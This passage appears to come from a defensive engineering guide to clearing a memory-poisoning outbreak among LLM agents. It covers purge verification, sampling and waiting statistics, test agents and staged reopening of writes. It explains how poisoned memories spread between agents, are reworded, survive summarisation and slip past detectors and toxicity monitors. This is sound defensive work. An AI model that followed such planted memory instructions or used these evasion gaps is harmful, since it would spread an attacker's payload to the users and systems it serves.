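An outbreak is over when no agent is infected and no shared store holds a poisoned entry that a clean agent could retrieve. A day without infected agents meets only the first part of this condition. In the 50-agent illustration, a single leftover poisoned entry has about a 55% chance of infecting nobody for 24 hours. A day without infections is even weaker evidence that the outbreak is over while agents have temporary protection.

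An outbreak isn't over while poisoned copies remain in search indexes or summaries. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* warns that contamination can reappear from them after an apparent clean-up. A poisoned offline backup doesn't prolong the outbreak unless someone restores it, so engineers should label or destroy it.

Engineers also need to confirm that each deletion took effect. The reference software for *memorywire*, a common format for memory operations, can send one delete command to several stores at once. If a store fails to respond, the software logs the error and continues with the others. Cognee, one of the memory products it connects to, doesn't expose the identifiers of individual records through its public interface, so outside software can't delete records one by one.

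### Checking a sample of the store

Suppose the store holds a million notes, of which 900 are poisoned. A random sample of n notes misses all 900 with probability (1 − 0.0009)^n, which falls to 5% at about 3,300 notes. An engineer who reads that many therefore has a 95% chance of finding at least one poisoned note.

Sampling notes is a good way to discover that a store is contaminated, but it can't easily show that the store is clean. Finding no poisoned entries in a sample of 3,300 notes only makes it unlikely that the store holds 900 or more. If a purge has removed 99% of 900 poisoned entries, nine remain, and the engineer would have to read about 283,000 notes for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only one remains, the sample has to cover 95% of the store for the same chance.

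Records of who wrote each note make the search much smaller. Suppose the logs show that infected agents wrote 18,000 of the million notes, and all 900 poisoned entries are among them. Then one in 20 of these notes is poisoned, and 59 random notes are enough to find one. If only nine poisoned entries are left, the engineer has to read about 5,100 of the 18,000, which a small team could do in a week or two. The smaller search misses any summaries that software made from those notes, unless the engineer adds them to the group.

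These numbers also hold only if the reader recognises every poisoned entry on sight. Someone who recognises half of them needs a first sample of about 6,700 notes instead of 3,300. If one version of the payload looks completely harmless, the reader will miss it however large the sample is.

### Waiting for new cases

Engineers can also let clean agents read the store and check whether any become infected. In the illustration, one leftover entry causes new infections at a rate of 0.0005 × 50 = 0.025 per hour. The chance that it causes none in t hours is e^(−0.025t), which falls to 5% after 120 hours. Five days without a new infection therefore give 95% confidence that the entry is gone. With nine leftover entries, there is a 95% chance of a new infection within about 13 hours.

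The 95% describes how reliable the test is, but the chance that the store is clean also depends on how good the purge was. If the engineers thought it 90% likely that one entry had survived, 120 quiet hours should lower that only to about 31%. They would need about 206 quiet hours in total, or about eight and a half days, to lower it to 5%.

Engineers also have to be able to notice new infections. A company that restarts every agent every two hours may wipe out an infection before anyone sees it, so the engineers should check each agent's context and files before the restart. If they notice only half of all infections, the wait doubles to 240 hours, or 10 days. Protected agents also lengthen the wait, because they are less likely to become infected and reveal that the outbreak is continuing. If 45 of the 50 agents have a defence that always works, only five can become infected, and reaching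 the same confidence takes 50 days even if the engineers notice every infection.

An agent can also read a poisoned entry and ignore it without comment. Engineers should therefore look for retrievals of suspicious entries as well as infections. The *memorywire* software logs every retrieval request, which helps if the company also records what each request returned.

### Entries that only rare tasks retrieve

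The 120-hour calculation uses an average value of b, but some entries come up far less often than the average. Suppose the leftover note concerns an old product that appears in one ticket every 90 days, and an agent that reads the note becomes infected 70% of the time. The note has a 96% chance of causing no infections during the 120 hours. Waiting for 95% confidence would take more than a year.

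If notes last 30 days on average, this one has about a 19% chance of causing a case before it expires. In a store without expiry, the ticket will come eventually, perhaps long after everyone has forgotten the outbreak.

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the effect of a stored text depends on the later task. They studied documents that lead an assistant to save a false memory about its user, which does nothing until a later conversation. Each assistant had its own memory, and the attack didn't spread between agents. To test the later stage, the researchers put 400 such memories among harmless ones and gave six models new tasks without the original document. Half the tasks were conversations of three to six turns, and half were agent tasks with files and tools. In each half, 100 tasks were on a subject related to the false memory and 100 were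 not.

| | Related tasks | Unrelated tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Memory retrieved, conversations | 90–95% | 3–8% |
| Memory retrieved, agent tasks | 94–98% | 13–18% |
| Memory used once in context, conversations | 42–85% | 0–6% |
| Memory used once in context, agent tasks | 60–89% | 6–17% |

The ranges cover the six models. A separate language model chose which memories to retrieve. With DeepSeek V4-Pro, multiplying the rates for conversations gives about an 81% chance that a related conversation reveals the memory and a 0.3% chance that an unrelated one does. Two related conversations would therefore reveal it about 96% of the time, and it would take about a thousand unrelated ones to match that. With GPT-5.4, the memory affected none of the 100 unrelated conversations, even when it was already in the context window.

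The result depends on how the software searches. Pulipaka and colleagues also tried a search that always returns the closest matches from a pool of 40 to 60 memories. When it returned 15 memories, they included the false one in 34% to 44% of unrelated conversations, only a little more often than a random choice would. For agent tasks, they included it at least 98% of the time, whether or not the task was related. The false memories in those tasks were work instructions, which resemble almost any request for work. The search would probably return them less often from a company database full of other work instructions.

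Test agents can run the rare tasks without waiting for customers to ask. A test agent is a disposable copy with the same model and search settings as the real agents, but with no protection, no access to outside systems, and imitation tools that record what it tries to write or send. Suppose the company sorts its tickets into 2,000 subjects and runs three test tickets on each, a total of 6,000 runs that the engineers can finish in a day or two. If an agent becomes infected 70% of the time when it reads the payload, the three tickets together miss an entry on that subject about 3% of the time. The true miss rate could be higher, because a model that ignores an entry once may usually ignore it.

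Past tickets don't cover subjects that nobody has asked about yet. Engineers can reach those subjects by using each note's own text as a query, so that every note comes up at least once. A million notes could mean a million runs, but engineers might test only the notes and summaries written since the outbreak began. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) proposes a related method that weakly activates stored memories to expose the poisoned ones, then suppresses those and keeps the rest.

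The test agents also need jobs in which they are likely to follow a planted instruction. Agents in *Hidden in Memory* did so in 90% of server-administration tasks but only 9% of social-media tasks, though the instructions also differed between fields, so the job alone may not explain the gap. It also helps to run the same queries on a control store that never held the payload. The survey describes a benchmark, After-DeleteBench, that compares deleted material with such a control. Any alarm from the control store is false, so the number of these alarms helps show how far to trust alarms from the cleaned store.

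### When a detector finds nothing

A purge that relies on a detector usually stops when the detector flags nothing more, though false memories may remain. *Hidden in Memory* reports that models usually reword what they save, and that a false memory can end up looking like an ordinary preference or work rule. The study's best scanner scored above 0.96 at locating planted instructions, but it read documents before they reached the assistant. Pulipaka and colleagues did not test it on the memories the assistant later saved, so its score doesn't show how well a similar scanner would purge a store.

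*State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* tested what happens when software summarises hostile text. The researchers simulated 200 pairs of forum threads in which agents running on GPT-4o mini replied in turn to a political post. The first agent was hostile in one thread of each pair and constructive in the other, and later agents received the same instructions in both. Each later agent read the message it was answering and a running summary of the thread. A toxicity classifier scored each summary and reply from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the threshold for a warning.

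Every summary scored below 0.5, so a monitor set to that usual threshold would have passed them all. Summaries from hostile threads averaged only 0.085, yet later replies averaged 0.141 in those threads, compared with 0.001 in the constructive ones. In one example, the summary dropped the insults but kept the confrontational framing, and the next agent replied with hostility.

Part of that gap may have come from the hostile message, since the next agent could usually read it too. When later agents saw only the summary, the gap was 0.097, but it was only 0.012 on the paper's other measure, which was averaged over each thread. The gap was also much smaller, at 0.015, with another model, Llama 3.1 8B. How much the summaries alone influenced later agents is therefore uncertain.

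The researchers conclude that software should clean text before summarising it. Rewriting finished summaries left a gap of 0.086, while removing or rewriting hostile messages before they were summarised left a gap of less than 0.001. But cleaning the messages first also kept them from the next agent, which would have reduced hostility even if summaries had no effect. The rule for finished summaries also applied only to those scoring above 0.5, and none had scored that high without the rule, so it isn't clear what the rule changed.

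A lower threshold would probably have caught more of the hostile summaries but also raised more false alarms. The paper reports that even at a threshold of 0.03 the classifier would have passed at least 99% of summaries, but this can't be right if the hostile ones averaged 0.085 and none reached 0.5.

Hostility also differs from a payload because these threads contained no instruction to copy it. A summary that loses the instruction to pass something on can't keep an outbreak going, even if it still affects what agents write. The study still gives engineers a good reason to judge summaries by their sources during a purge. If software made a summary from a poisoned note, they should delete it whatever its score and make a new one from clean notes. If they can't tell which notes went into a summary, they can copy the study's design and give two test agents the same task, one with the suspect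 summary and one without.

### Telling a missed entry from a missed agent

If a new case appears during the wait, the engineers need to know whether they missed a poisoned entry or an infected agent.

| What to check | Sign of a missed entry | Sign of a missed agent |
|---|---|---|
| What new cases have in common | They retrieved the same note | They received messages from the same agent |
| A reset of every agent at once | New cases return | New cases stop |
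| Blocking reads from the store | New cases stop | New cases continue |
| Wording of the payload | Matches an old stored copy | Has changed since the old copies |

A shared note is weak evidence when there are only two cases. Suppose each of the 50 agents handles one ticket an hour and retrieves five notes for it. If these retrievals cover 1,200 notes a day and five different agents read each note, a given pair of agents will share about ten notes a day by chance. A given group of four will share even one note only about once in 40 days. The engineers should also compare the cases with clean agents that did similar work, because agents with similar tickets retrieve similar notes.

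One missed entry can also produce cases that seem to have spread from agent to agent. For example, if an agent picks up the payload from a note and passes it to three others in messages, only the first agent will have retrieved anything suspicious. The engineers should therefore trace each chain back to its earliest case before they look for a shared note.

Resetting every agent at once is the clearest test, provided that the reset clears private memories and undelivered messages. A case that appears afterwards can't come from an agent that was infected before the reset. One leftover entry takes 40 hours on average to infect an agent, so a quiet first day doesn't show that the source was an agent. A new case doesn't prove that this particular store is the source, because an attacker may have sent the payload again or the agents may be reading it from an outside website.

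Wording is the least reliable of the four signs because agents copy some payloads word for word, which makes the text the same either way.

Once the engineers suspect a note, they can delete it from a copy of the store and run the infected agent's task again. *MemPoison* (2026) tested this step on known poisoned entries. After deletion and a fresh search, more than 90% of the poisoned responses became clean. One clean run isn't enough, because an agent that becomes infected 70% of the time will stay clean in three runs out of ten anyway. If no note is an obvious suspect, *MemAudit* (2026) ranks the stored memories by how much each contributed to the harm and how unusual it looks. Removing the highest-ranked memories substantially reduced attack success in two test settings.

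The engineers also need to know when the entry arrived. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, compares snapshots of an agent's memory to separate the original poison from copies written in later sessions. The engineers can do the same with a snapshot taken right after the purge. If the entry is in the snapshot, the purge missed it; otherwise, something wrote it later, most likely an infected agent or a summarizing program.

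### Reopening writes in stages

Agents can read the store during the wait while writes stay closed. An infection then shows that something is left but can't add new entries. When the engineers reopen writes, they can start with a few agents. If a share w of the agents can write, and those agents are typical of the rest, the reproduction number in the illustration is

R0 = 0.2 + 1.8w.

This stays below 1 as long as at most 22 of the 50 agents can write. Within that limit, a missed entry can still cause cases but not a lasting outbreak.

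| Stage | Agents that can write | R0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.2 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 50 | 2.0 |

A reasonable rule is to move to the next stage only after 120 hours with no new case, no alarm from the test agents, and no payload in the notes written during the stage. At one note an hour, ten agents write 1,200 notes in that time, few enough to check them all. If a case appears, the engineers block writes again, find the source, delete everything written since the stage began, and restart the 120-hour count after removing the source. Agents outside the writing group can save their notes to a queue. The *memorywire* software has a setting for this, which hides a new entry from searches until a reviewer approves it.

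The last step needs the most care because it takes R0 from 0.92 to 2. By then the store has been quiet for 360 hours, and an entry that agents retrieve at the average rate would have had about one chance in 8,000 of going unnoticed for that long. Entries that only rare tasks retrieve could still be there. To guard against those, the engineers can keep R0 below 1 by cutting the average life of notes to less than 13 days before they let all 50 agents write. They can lengthen the life of notes again after the test agents have covered the rare subjects.
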